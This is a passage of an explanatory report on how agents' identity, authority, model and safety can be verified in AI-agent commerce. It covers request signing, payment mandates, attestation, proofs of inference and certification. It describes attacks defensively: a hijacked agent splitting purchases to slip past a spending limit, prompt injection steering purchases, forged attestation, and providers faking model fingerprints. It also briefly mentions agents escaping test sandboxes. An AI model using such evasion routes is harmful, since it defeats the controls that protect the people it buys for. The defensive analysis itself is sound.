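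| Drake, declared level | Possession of a software key that nobody has enrolled before | Optional memorable name |

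## How does an agent prove who sent it and what it may do?

A registry entry for a shopping agent helps an airline only if the airline can tell that a request comes from that agent. Websites have long relied on weak clues. A program can send its name in the User-Agent field, but any other program can send the same name. A website can check whether a request comes from an operator's internet addresses, but many operators rent their addresses from cloud companies, which makes ownership hard to trace. A shared password is safer, but the agent would need a separate one for every website.

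### Web Bot Auth: signing each request

Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a digital signature. The current version is an IETF working group draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). The scheme works in five steps.

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a web address it controls, such as a standard location on fares.example.com.
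2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs parts of the request. It attaches the signature, a list of the parts it covers and the web address of the public key.
3. The airline's server fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a recent copy. A company that filters the airline's traffic can do this instead.
4. The server checks the signature and its expiry time.
5. The airline applies its own rules to decide whether to allow the request.

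The signature must cover the airline's domain or the full address of the page. The only other things it must cover are the web address of the key, a fingerprint of the key, the signature's creation and expiry times, and a label that marks it as Web Bot Auth. A signature that covers only the domain is valid for any page on the airline's site, so anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which still leaves time for someone to misuse a copied signature.

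An agent can limit this kind of replay by signing more of the request. If it signs the page's path, a thief can reuse the signature only on that page. If it also signs a hash of the request's contents, nobody can alter them. To stop exact copies, the agent can include a one-time number, and the airline can reject any number it has seen before. The airline's server has to check and record each number in a single step, or two copies that arrive together could both pass. The draft leaves this check to each website, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that a request is new.

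The agent's identifier is the web address, so the company can replace its keys without losing its reputation. But if an airline stores every public key it fetches without recording which address each came from, an impostor could publish a key at its own address, wait for the airline to store it, and then sign requests that claim to come from fares.example.com. The draft therefore requires websites to look up the address and key together. The draft provides no way to revoke a stolen key, which keeps working until websites refresh their copies.

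A valid signature shows that whoever signed the request holds a key published at a certain address. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised what it is doing. Meunier and Major also advise against tying keys to individual people, since websites could use the keys to track those people. So the airline can recognise the shopping company's agent, but it needs another way to learn about the traveller.

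### Delegation: a token with limits

The airline still needs to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for what it is trying to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes these needs and proposes adding credentials for agents to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues took up the same subject in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect.

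The usual solution is a signed token. The traveller logs in to the airline's website and approves a request from the shopping agent, and the airline's login server issues a token. The token might name the traveller's account as the principal and the shopping agent as the party allowed to use it, with a scope of searching for fares and buying one return ticket, and an expiry of Friday at midnight. When the agent tries to buy the ticket, the airline checks the token's signature and expiry date, that the agent holds the right key, and that the scope includes the purchase. The airline would reject a request to cancel other bookings because the scope doesn't include it.

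The scope should narrow when the agent passes work to another agent. A subagent that only compares fares doesn't need permission to buy anything, and its token could expire after ten minutes. In general, a subagent's token should contain no permission that its parent's token lacks and should expire no later. The parent can ask the login server for a narrower token. In some designs it can instead add a signed restriction to its own token, and the airline then has to check the original token and every restriction added to it.

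Spending limits need more care, because permissions that are each narrow enough can add up to too much. If an agent with a 400-euro limit gives 17 subagents a 400-euro limit each, no subagent has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend 6,800 euros, so someone has to keep a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves the money against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit before issuing a single-use credential. This should prevent overspending, but every purchase then depends on a shared record being available and up to date.

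Companies already let programs identify themselves to one another without passwords. The platform that starts a program gives it a short-lived credential, and engineers call the running program a workload. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating agents as workloads, combining OAuth with WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF project on identifying workloads. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an insider's account of the draft, argues that the field has "an assembly gap" because the necessary standards exist but nobody has put them together for agents. The draft's IETF status page shows that a working group has adopted it under a new name, which gives it more standing than most proposals for agent identity.

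Reusing tested standards is sensible, but agents are only partly comparable to workloads. A payroll program does much the same thing every month, so if you know which program is running, you can largely predict what it will do. An agent chooses its own steps, so controlling it depends more on limiting its permissions.

### The vLEI: which company is behind the agent

A token from the airline's own login server works because the traveller already has an account there. When two companies' agents have never dealt with each other, each needs proof from an issuer that both trust. GLEIF's signed company credential, the verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI), is meant to supply that proof.

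The proof is a chain of credentials that starts with GLEIF, which authorises issuers. An issuer gives a credential to a company, and the company can give credentials to people who hold certain roles. Anyone can trace a credential back to the company's public LEI record. Identity Week's *ISO standardises GLEIF's digital organisational identity* reports that ISO has extended its LEI standard to cover these credentials.

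For agents, GLEIF proposes that the company add another link stating the agent's authority and its limits. A supplier could then check that a purchasing agent works for a particular manufacturer and may order up to a certain amount. This would fill the gap left by registries that check only a domain name. But GLEIF (2026) accepts that agent payments need more than identity, including software that enforces the limits when a payment is made.

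The vLEI is less useful for the traveller, because people on holiday don't have LEIs. It could identify the company that runs the shopping agent or, on a business trip, the traveller's employer, but it doesn't show that a company is honest or solvent.

### What the payment schemes let a merchant check

Visa and Mastercard both base their agent schemes on signed web requests. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that Visa vets agents before giving each a key, which lets Visa decide which agents merchants will recognise. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the merchant reconstructs the signed text from the request and checks it with the agent's public key. According to Visa, the request also indicates that the agent is there to view or buy a specific product, and can include data that help the merchant recognise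 the customer.

Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard is adding Web Bot Auth to its Agent Pay scheme and that American Express also plans to use Web Bot Auth. Mastercard advises merchants to test several checks besides the agent's signature. One uses a token to link the request to a customer's account, so the customer keeps any loyalty benefits. Others verify the signature on the payment data and use a one-time number and a hash to detect reused or substituted data.

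Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents, called mandates, to record what the customer approved. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Mastercard and Google introduced a related format, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, says AP2 defines how companies create and share a customer's approval, while Verifiable Intent lets banks and merchants prove that approval without relying on one company's private logs.

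The FIDO Alliance is the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords with keys stored on people's devices. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it has given the group control of AP2. The FIDO Alliance says a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now using both contributions to write common specifications.

| Scheme | What a merchant can check | Whom the merchant has to trust |
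|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The request carries a signature from a key published at a certain address | Whoever controls that address |
| vLEI | A named company stands behind the agent, and has authorised it if the credential covers this | GLEIF and its issuers |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa has admitted the agent, and the agent intends to view or buy a product | Visa |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The agent's signature, the customer's account and the payment data | Mastercard |
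| AP2 | Someone approved the purchase of certain items from this merchant | The issuer of the customer's credential, or the agent's provider |

The last entry in the table doesn't show that AP2 has two versions, which differ in who signs the mandate. In one, the customer signs with a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank. In the other, the agent's provider shows the customer the mandate and signs it with the provider's own key. The second version is easier to set up, but the merchant has only the provider's word that the customer agreed.

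### A 400-euro limit and a 450-euro ticket

Suppose the traveller wants a return ticket from Paris to Lisbon for no more than 400 euros and will be asleep when the agent buys it. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase of this kind. Before going to bed, the traveller signs "open" mandates, which set limits without naming a final purchase. Once the agent finds a flight, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact transaction. If the agent also uses Web Bot Auth, the purchase involves these signed objects:

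| Object | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | The company running the agent | The airline's domain, the key's address and an expiry time |
| Open checkout mandate | The traveller | This airline, a list of acceptable flights and the agent's public key |
| Open payment mandate | The traveller | A maximum of 40,000 euro cents, this airline as the only payee, the agent's public key, an expiry time and a link to the open checkout mandate |
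| Checkout | The airline | The chosen flight and its price |
| Closed checkout mandate | The agent | A hash of the airline's checkout |
| Closed payment mandate | The agent | The exact amount, the payee and the same hash |
| Receipt | Whoever accepts or rejects a mandate | The result and a hash of the mandate |

The cheapest flight on the list costs 450 euros, and the agent tries to buy it anyway. Its web request passes because the key is genuine. The purchase would also pass the airline's own checks, because AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines limits on the merchant and the items but not the price.

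The payment fails at the traveller's bank, which acts as AP2's "credential provider". The bank finds that 45,000 cents exceeds the limit of 40,000, so it refuses to release the payment token the airline needs to collect the money. It returns a signed receipt with an error code. AP2's *Agent Authorization* includes a code, `invalid_mandate`, for an action that the mandate doesn't permit. The agent can then try a cheaper flight under the same open mandates or wake the traveller.

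An agent determined to spend more could try other ways around the limit:

| What the agent tries | Who should stop it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the traveller's limit to 500 euros | The bank | The traveller's signature no longer matches |
| Approve 400 euros for the 450-euro ticket | The payment processor | The approved amount doesn't match the charge |
| Use its approval for a 390-euro ticket to pay for this one | The payment processor | The hash belongs to a different checkout |
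| Buy two 390-euro tickets with the same open mandates | Possibly nobody | Each payment is under 400 euros |

The last attempt exposes the same problem as the 17 subagents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. But a hijacked agent might ignore that rule, and AP2 allows but does not require banks to reject overlapping purchases. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a total budget, which requires the bank to add up past payments, but that budget is meant for mandates the agent may use repeatedly. To enforce the 400-euro limit, a bank should therefore track what each mandate has already paid for.

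The AP2 specification defines amounts in spending limits as whole cents, but one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50 dollars. Software that made the same mistake could turn a 400-euro limit into four euros. The checkout mandate is also awkward for flights, because the traveller has to approve a list of specific items in advance and AP2 has no built-in rule for "arrives by Friday". Developers can add one, but any merchant whose software doesn't recognise it must reject the mandate.

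None of this protects a traveller whose agent can pay without a mandate. Once both sides have agreed to use mandates, UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which adapts AP2 to a wider shopping protocol, requires the merchant to refuse any checkout that lacks one. But an agent that knows the traveller's card number could still use an airline's ordinary payment page, where no software would check the 400-euro limit.

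### A hijacked agent still signs correctly

Suppose the traveller's list includes a direct flight for 180 euros and one with two overnight stops for 395. Hostile text on a travel website causes the agent to buy the worse flight. The agent holds the right key, the airline is an approved payee, and the price is under the limit, so the signatures are valid and every check passes. The purchase is one of those the traveller approved, but not one they would have chosen.

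Language models are vulnerable to this because they don't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) explains. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) found that in all ten trials, hostile text changed which product a test AP2 agent ranked first while the mandates remained cryptographically valid, which shows that signatures don't protect the agent's choice. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, and the customer still had to approve the purchase, so the result is only weak evidence of how often current agents would complete a bad purchase.

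AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, has to check the mandates, so hostile text cannot make the bank ignore the limit. A misled agent may waste the traveller's 400 euros, but it shouldn't be able to empty the account. This is probably the right approach for payments, as long as someone tracks the total spent.

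Restricting what an agent may do works less well for permissions that have no natural limit. A hijacked agent with access to a traveller's email could forward every message without exceeding its permissions, and a spending cap would not reduce the harm. A trusted signature may increase the harm if websites give recognised agents more access than unknown ones.

The agent also drafts the mandate that the traveller signs. If hostile text reaches the agent at that stage, it could propose a limit of 4,000 euros or add a dishonest seller to the list. AP2 requires ordinary code to display the terms, so the agent cannot show one limit and submit another for signature. But the traveller still has to read the terms, and people often approve such screens with little thought.

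A merchant or bank can ask the traveller to approve the final purchase instead of relying on the open mandates. The traveller would then see the two overnight stops before paying, but would have to be awake to approve the purchase.

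## Can anyone prove which model and code an agent is running?

The signatures on a purchase show whose keys an agent used, but not which model chose the flight or which program sent the request. An airline might care about both, because an old model may be easier to hijack, and the airline may have agreed to accept only a version of the agent that asks the traveller before buying a non-refundable ticket. The company that runs the shopping agent can state what it uses, or it can use remote attestation, which replaces the company's word with a report signed by a chip.

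### How remote attestation works

The chip needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use TEEs to protect keys and fingerprint checks, and that cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". Intel and AMD make the main versions for servers. The airline could check the shopping agent as follows.

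1. An auditor whom the airline trusts examines the agent's software and publishes its hash.
2. When the agent starts, the processor hashes the software as it loads it into the TEE. This hash is the measurement.
3. The airline sends a one-time number, so that the company can't reuse an old report.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the one-time number and the agent's public key. It signs with an attestation key, and a chain of certificates links that key to the chip's maker.
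5. The airline checks the certificates, the signature and the number, and compares the measurement with the auditor's hash.

The report includes the agent's public key because the company could otherwise show a report from one machine and send requests from another. If every check passes, the airline has good evidence that the approved software started in a genuine TEE. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of this evidence depends on the TEE's design, how current the list of approved hashes is, and the chip maker's attestation service.

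A hash is useful to the airline only after someone has matched it to software they have examined. If the company keeps its code secret, the airline has to rely on an auditor who has seen it. Every update changes the hash, so the auditor has to approve each release before the airline will accept it.

### What the measurement covers

| Part of the agent | Can the measurement cover it? | What remains unknown |
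|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | Yes | Whether it has bugs |
| System prompt | Yes, if it loads with the code | What other text reaches the model later |
| Guardrails (filters on the agent's inputs and actions) | Yes, if they run in the TEE | How much they catch |
| Tools on other servers | No | What those servers run and whether their answers are true |
| Model weights | Yes, if the model runs in the TEE | How the model behaves |
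| Memory and web pages | Not usually, because they arrive after the agent starts | Whether they contain hostile instructions |

Running a large model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) is practical. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this adds at most about 30% to the cost of running the model, and notes that recent graphics chips support it even for leading models.

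Some designs measure much less. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* compares an agent's model, selected tools and system prompt with approved versions just before the agent runs. It doesn't measure the compiled program, its container or the machine. It also doesn't repeat the check on agents that the request reaches later, so if the shopping agent passed and then handed the work to 17 subagents, nobody would check the subagents. The operator's own software makes the comparison and produces no signed report. The check could alert an honest operator to tampering, but it would give the airline no evidence that the operator was telling the truth.

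Nvidia has moved some of the checking onto separate hardware. It introduced its Open Agent Safety Platform in September, after several AI developers reported that agents had broken out of test environments (NVIDIA, 2026). One part, OpenShell, confines the agent to a sandbox. The other, Sentry, monitors the agent's traffic and can block it. Sentry runs on a separate chip on the machine's only path to the model, so it would be hard for a hijacked agent to switch off. The platform mainly helps operators control their own agents. An airline dealing with one of those agents would also need signed evidence showing that the monitor was running and which rules it enforced.

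### When the operator can open the machine

In 2025, academic researchers broke the attestation of Intel's and AMD's server chips. They needed physical access to the server to attach a cheap device between the processor and its memory. Some obtained keys that let them sign false reports, so an unprotected computer could pass as a protected one. Intel and AMD had designed their chips to resist hostile software, and replied that such physical attacks were outside what their products were meant to withstand. Nvidia's white paper on its H100 chip, quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, also puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" out of scope.

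This exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company and worries about hackers, but much less so for agents, because the party the airline wants to check may own the machine. Attestation is so more convincing when the agent runs in the data centre of a company that has no stake in the purchase and guards its hardware well. The airline then also needs to know where the machine is, which a report on the software alone doesn't show.

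### The model is usually somewhere else

Most companies that run agents don't run the model. Their software sends each prompt to a model provider's interface (API) and receives text back. The shopping company could attest that its code asks for a particular model by name, but it has no access to the machine that answers. Only the provider could attest to that machine. Grigor and colleagues consider this infeasible for most large services, because those services would have to change the systems that serve their models. noze reports that a company today can show an auditor a log instead, and that Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't keep one unless the customer turns logging on.

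The provider has a reason to cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a service that advertises a 70-billion-parameter model but answers with an 8-billion-parameter one. A reseller between the agent and the provider has the same incentive and often less reputation to lose.

The best evidence of model substitution concerns resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers used in 187 academic papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of them. The team tested 24 endpoints, each offering one model through one of three resellers, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% of medical exam questions right through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues don't treat this as proof of fraud, since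 unstable service can also change answers, and even a match with another model's answers only makes substitution probable.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They compared answers from 20 resellers with those from the official APIs. The answers differed at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, but at only two of the other ten. The sample was small and not random, and the gap between the groups could be chance (p = 0.07). When they retested 35 combinations of reseller and model two to three weeks later, seven had changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse. The test can't identify which model answered, because a reseller that altered the prompt or settings would also produce different answers.

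They also found that four resellers returned tool calls (instructions for the agent's software to do something) although the request had disabled tools. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) than the official API did for the same request. So even a reseller that provides the genuine model can alter the agent's requests or the model's answers. Neither audit shows that the large developers substitute models on their own APIs, since both used those APIs as the standard of comparison.

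### Testing the answers

Anyone who can send prompts can run tests like these without the provider's help, but the tests often wrongly flag honest providers as having replaced the model. Switching off a model's reasoning mode or adding a system prompt changes its answers, even though the model is the same. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing methods on an honest service running Qwen3.5-27B. When the service switched reasoning off, three of the six flagged it every time.

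CertClaim first records how the claimed model behaves in each configuration the provider is allowed to use. It rejects the provider's claim only if none of those configurations explains all the evidence. On average, it detected 97% of substitutes at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest services. It did worse with blends of two closely related models. For one small coding model, it detected only 73% of substitutes when the threshold was strict enough to avoid all false positives.

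A provider can also cheat on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) targets providers that send a tenth of their traffic to a cheaper model. Its audit uses 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in API charges. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time, and caught cheating at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Those error rates may be good enough for a company choosing a supplier, but not for an airline deciding about a single purchase. Providers can also prepare for the tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites researchers who trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

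The airline could leave the testing to a credential issuer. In Xu, Liu and colleagues' *AgentDID* (2026), the model's developer uses a secret setting to hide a statistical pattern, or watermark, in everything the model writes, and publishes a detector for it. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt and runs the detector on the answer. If the detector finds the watermark, the issuer signs a credential that names the model.

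The credential describes the agent only on the day of the test. An operator could forward the issuer's prompt to the genuine model, collect the credential and then serve customers with a cheaper model. AgentDID also checks the agent at each interaction, for example by having it summarise a text, look up the date and compute a hash. This shows that the agent is online and its tools work, but many models could pass. The scheme's security proof assumes that issuers are honest and that nobody can forge the watermark, and the test only works if the developer watermarks its model.

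### Recording what the provider sent

Grigor and colleagues try to prove where each answer came from instead of guessing from its style. In their system, VET, a published document lists an agent's model and tools and how to verify each. The document's hash is the agent's identifier. As the agent works, it builds a verifiable execution trace, a record of its steps with a proof for each.

For calls to a model's API, a notary provides the proof. The agent's software and the notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the provider. Neither can complete it alone, and only the agent's software can read the messages. The notary then signs a commitment to the conversation, a short value that fixes its contents without revealing them. The operator can later disclose selected parts, such as the model's name and answer, while hiding its own password. The airline checks those parts against the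 notary's signature and the provider's certificate.

The first notarised message took 15–80% longer than an ordinary call. By the 32nd message in a conversation, each call took roughly two to seven times as long, because the agent resends the whole history each time. A faster option is to send the traffic through a TEE that signs a record of it. This added only about 1–20% to the call time, but the TEE can read everything, including passwords. The team built a trading agent that used the TEE for public market prices and a notary for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each decision took 5.8 seconds, which is fast enough for occasional trades and probably for buying a plane ticket.

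A notarised record would expose a shopping company that claimed to use a developer's official API but bought access from a cheap reseller, because the reseller's server has a different certificate. It wouldn't expose a developer that secretly ran a smaller model, because VET assumes providers are honest. An operator can also run the agent several times and show only the result it likes, or present an old proof as new.

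### Proving the computation itself

A cryptographic proof of inference could catch a dishonest provider. The provider publishes a commitment to its model's weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer from that prompt. The provider's software expresses the calculation as a huge set of equations. The verifier checks random combinations of these equations, and a false step would almost certainly make the check fail. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights. The verifier doesn't have to trust the provider or a chip maker.

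Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, which produces such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters. This supersedes the view of Grigor and colleagues in December 2025 that the proofs were practical only for small models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the code is public. The table combines figures from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

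| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 41–50 times the ordinary computation | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 71–93 times as long as the model takes to read the same text | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That is trivial next to a 400-euro ticket, but if an agent made 200 model calls of that length while comparing fares, proving them all would cost nearly $13. Sable also isn't suitable for secret models, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights.

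Rounding is an obstacle as well as speed. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and tiny differences in rounding between machines can change the next word. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time and scores nearly as well on standard tests. But it is a slightly different model, and the proof applies only if the provider serves that version. FlashProve's default setting proves only one token of an answer. It doesn't check the model's random choices among likely words, and a reply that has been cut short still passes.

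In Song's design, the provider serves its ordinary model and later proves a random sample of the work. If a fraction *σ* of the computation is wrong and the proof covers *k* random pieces, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − *σ*)^*k*. With half the work wrong and 105 pieces checked, the chance of missing it is about 2^−105. It has to be that small because a provider could discard failed proofs and try again, and Song allows for 2^64 attempts. The design's weakness is that at the default threshold of half, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation.

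To check any of these proofs, the airline would need to see the shopping company's request to the model, which may include the traveller's messages and budget. It would also need attestation or something similar for the rest of the agent, because the company's code could ignore the model's answer and book a different flight.

### The right program can still do the wrong thing

Even if every part of the agent came with a perfect proof, the airline would know only which program was running. The hijacked agent that bought the flight with two overnight stops would still have passed, because its code, system prompt and weights were all the approved ones. Song says his proofs don't cover, among other things, whether the information outside tools return is true.

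Researchers knew about this limit long before AI agents. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes earlier attempts to attest to what a program does while it runs, as well as the code it started with. It proposes a system that attests whether the observed actions of agents on shared supercomputers stay within rules derived from their assigned jobs. That is closer to what the airline wants to know, but someone has to write the rules, and a foolish purchase could still comply with them.

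A hash is more informative once someone has tested the program it identifies, because it can then show that the version in use is the one that passed. The hash's value to the airline therefore depends on how good the test was.

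## Can a certificate show that an agent behaves safely?

Even if the shopping agent's hash matches an approved version, the airline has to find out what the approval was based on. Some certificates cover how a company manages AI, and others cover one deployed agent. Researchers have also proposed certificates for single actions, such as buying a ticket.

| Certificate | Who tests | What they examine | How often | What the certificate asserts |
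|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited certification body | The company's system for managing AI | A certification audit, then surveillance | The company manages AI through a sound process |
| SOC 2 Type II | An independent accountant | The company's security controls | Once for each review period | The controls worked during that period |
| AIUC-1 | The standard's owner tests the agent, and an auditor reviews the evidence | A deployed agent | An audit every year and technical tests every quarter | The agent met the standard when assessed |
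| Certificate of validity (proposed) | The recipient's software checks a proof | One action | Before each action | The action satisfies a stated rule |

### Certifying the company

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. According to the AI vendor Fini, it requires a documented management system with controls over risk and over each stage of an AI system's life. An auditor can confirm all this without watching an agent act. Hsu and colleagues point out that the certificate does not cover how any particular agent behaves. The shopping company could follow its review procedure exactly and still approve an agent that buys the wrong tickets.

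SOC 2 reports have a similar limit. In these reports, accountants assess a company's controls over its information systems, using criteria from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). The AICPA is now consulting on changes to those criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A SOC 2 report might show that the shopping company restricts who can read travellers' card numbers, but it wouldn't normally show whether a hostile web page can make the agent misuse one.

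An auditor can examine an agent's conduct instead. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests a separate engagement under ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work, to check whether a particular system has kept to its mandate.

### AIUC-1: testing the agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the process usually takes four to eight weeks.

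1. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies, documents and technical safeguards.
2. AIUC helps the company to close them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with prompts designed to cause invented facts, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and other failures.
4. The auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that each agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements for third parties to test the agent for harmful or out-of-scope answers at least every three months.

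In October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, an accounting body, had formed a partnership with AIUC. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the partnership as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments. A month later, BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" with the AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

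Certified companies sometimes overstate what their certification shows. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to auditors, announced that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely". Zeltser more accurately advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agents to submit. Auditors can accept documents alone as evidence for some controls that call for judgment.

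The airline would therefore have to check that the certificate covers the agent, model version and tools making the purchases. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lets certified companies add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entries in its public registry. Because the mark appears beside the company's name, it is easy to miss that the tests covered only certain agents. Zeltser also sees a conflict of interest, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available.

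### A reliability claim with stated limits

A claim that an agent is safe is too vague to test. The Agent Reliability Profile, the draft certificate that Hsu and colleagues designed for banks, replaces it with a claim about one deployment, *D*, under stated conditions:

S(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

*T* is the agent's level of autonomy and *O* is the setting it works in. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the types of action it may and may not take, and *C* is the set of controls around it. The Profile adds the evidence, the minimum results the agent must achieve, the conditions that end the claim, and the signatures of the issuer and a named owner.

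One worked example is a bank's coding agent. It may read code, run tests, draft changes and propose them for review, but it may not merge or deploy changes, or read secrets such as passwords. A person must approve every merge. The claim lasts for one month, or until the model, tools or controls change materially.

Each part of this claim can turn out to be false. If the approval logs show that reviewers accept everything without reading it, the agent is working with more autonomy than the Profile states. If its login would let it deploy code, the claim about prohibited actions is false even if the agent has never tried. An agent that misses a minimum result can't have a Profile, however good its average performance. The overall level of assurance is the lowest of the levels for autonomy, setting, actions and controls, so an independent test of the agent's permissions doesn't raise the overall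 level if nobody tested its controls.

Hsu and colleagues separate this claim from the agent's identity. The agent's credential could refer to its Profile, which would let a payment service confirm that the agent contacting it is the deployment the bank assessed. The separation is sensible because the agent could keep the same identifier for years while its Profile lapsed every month.

Hsu and colleagues have yet to settle who would qualify as an independent assessor at the highest level of assurance.

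### What 300 successful tests show

Suppose an assessor gives the shopping agent 300 independent booking tasks, drawn at random from the kind of work it does, and it completes all of them without a serious mistake. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest failure rate that would still give the agent a 5% chance of passing is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

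If the agent passes all 300 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. An agent that makes 10,000 similar bookings a day could therefore still fail about 100 times a day. Its failure rate may well be much lower, but 300 tests are too few to distinguish a very good agent from a fairly good one. An agent that fails once in every 1,000 bookings, or ten times a day, would pass all 300 tests about 74% of the time.

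| Tests passed with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 bookings at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above 1% would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular agent fails less than 1% of the time. A company can improve its odds by repeating the test. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would have about an even chance of passing at least one of 14 separate attempts, so a certificate should state how many attempts the company made.

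The tests must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one booking request may reveal little more than a single request would. Singh (2026) likewise notes in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that an agent's related actions within one task don't count as separate trials.

AIUC's thousands of hostile prompts don't produce a bound of this kind. Testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so the prompts don't represent ordinary bookings. An agent that resists them all is probably well protected against those attacks, but an attacker will look for one that the testers didn't try.

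The bound also fails when real tasks differ from the tests. Suppose every test involved a single airline, but 5% of real bookings combine flights from two. If the agent got all of those bookings wrong, its overall failure rate could be as high as 6%, or about 600 failures a day. Such a bad result is unlikely, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the 300 tests.

### When the agent changes after certification

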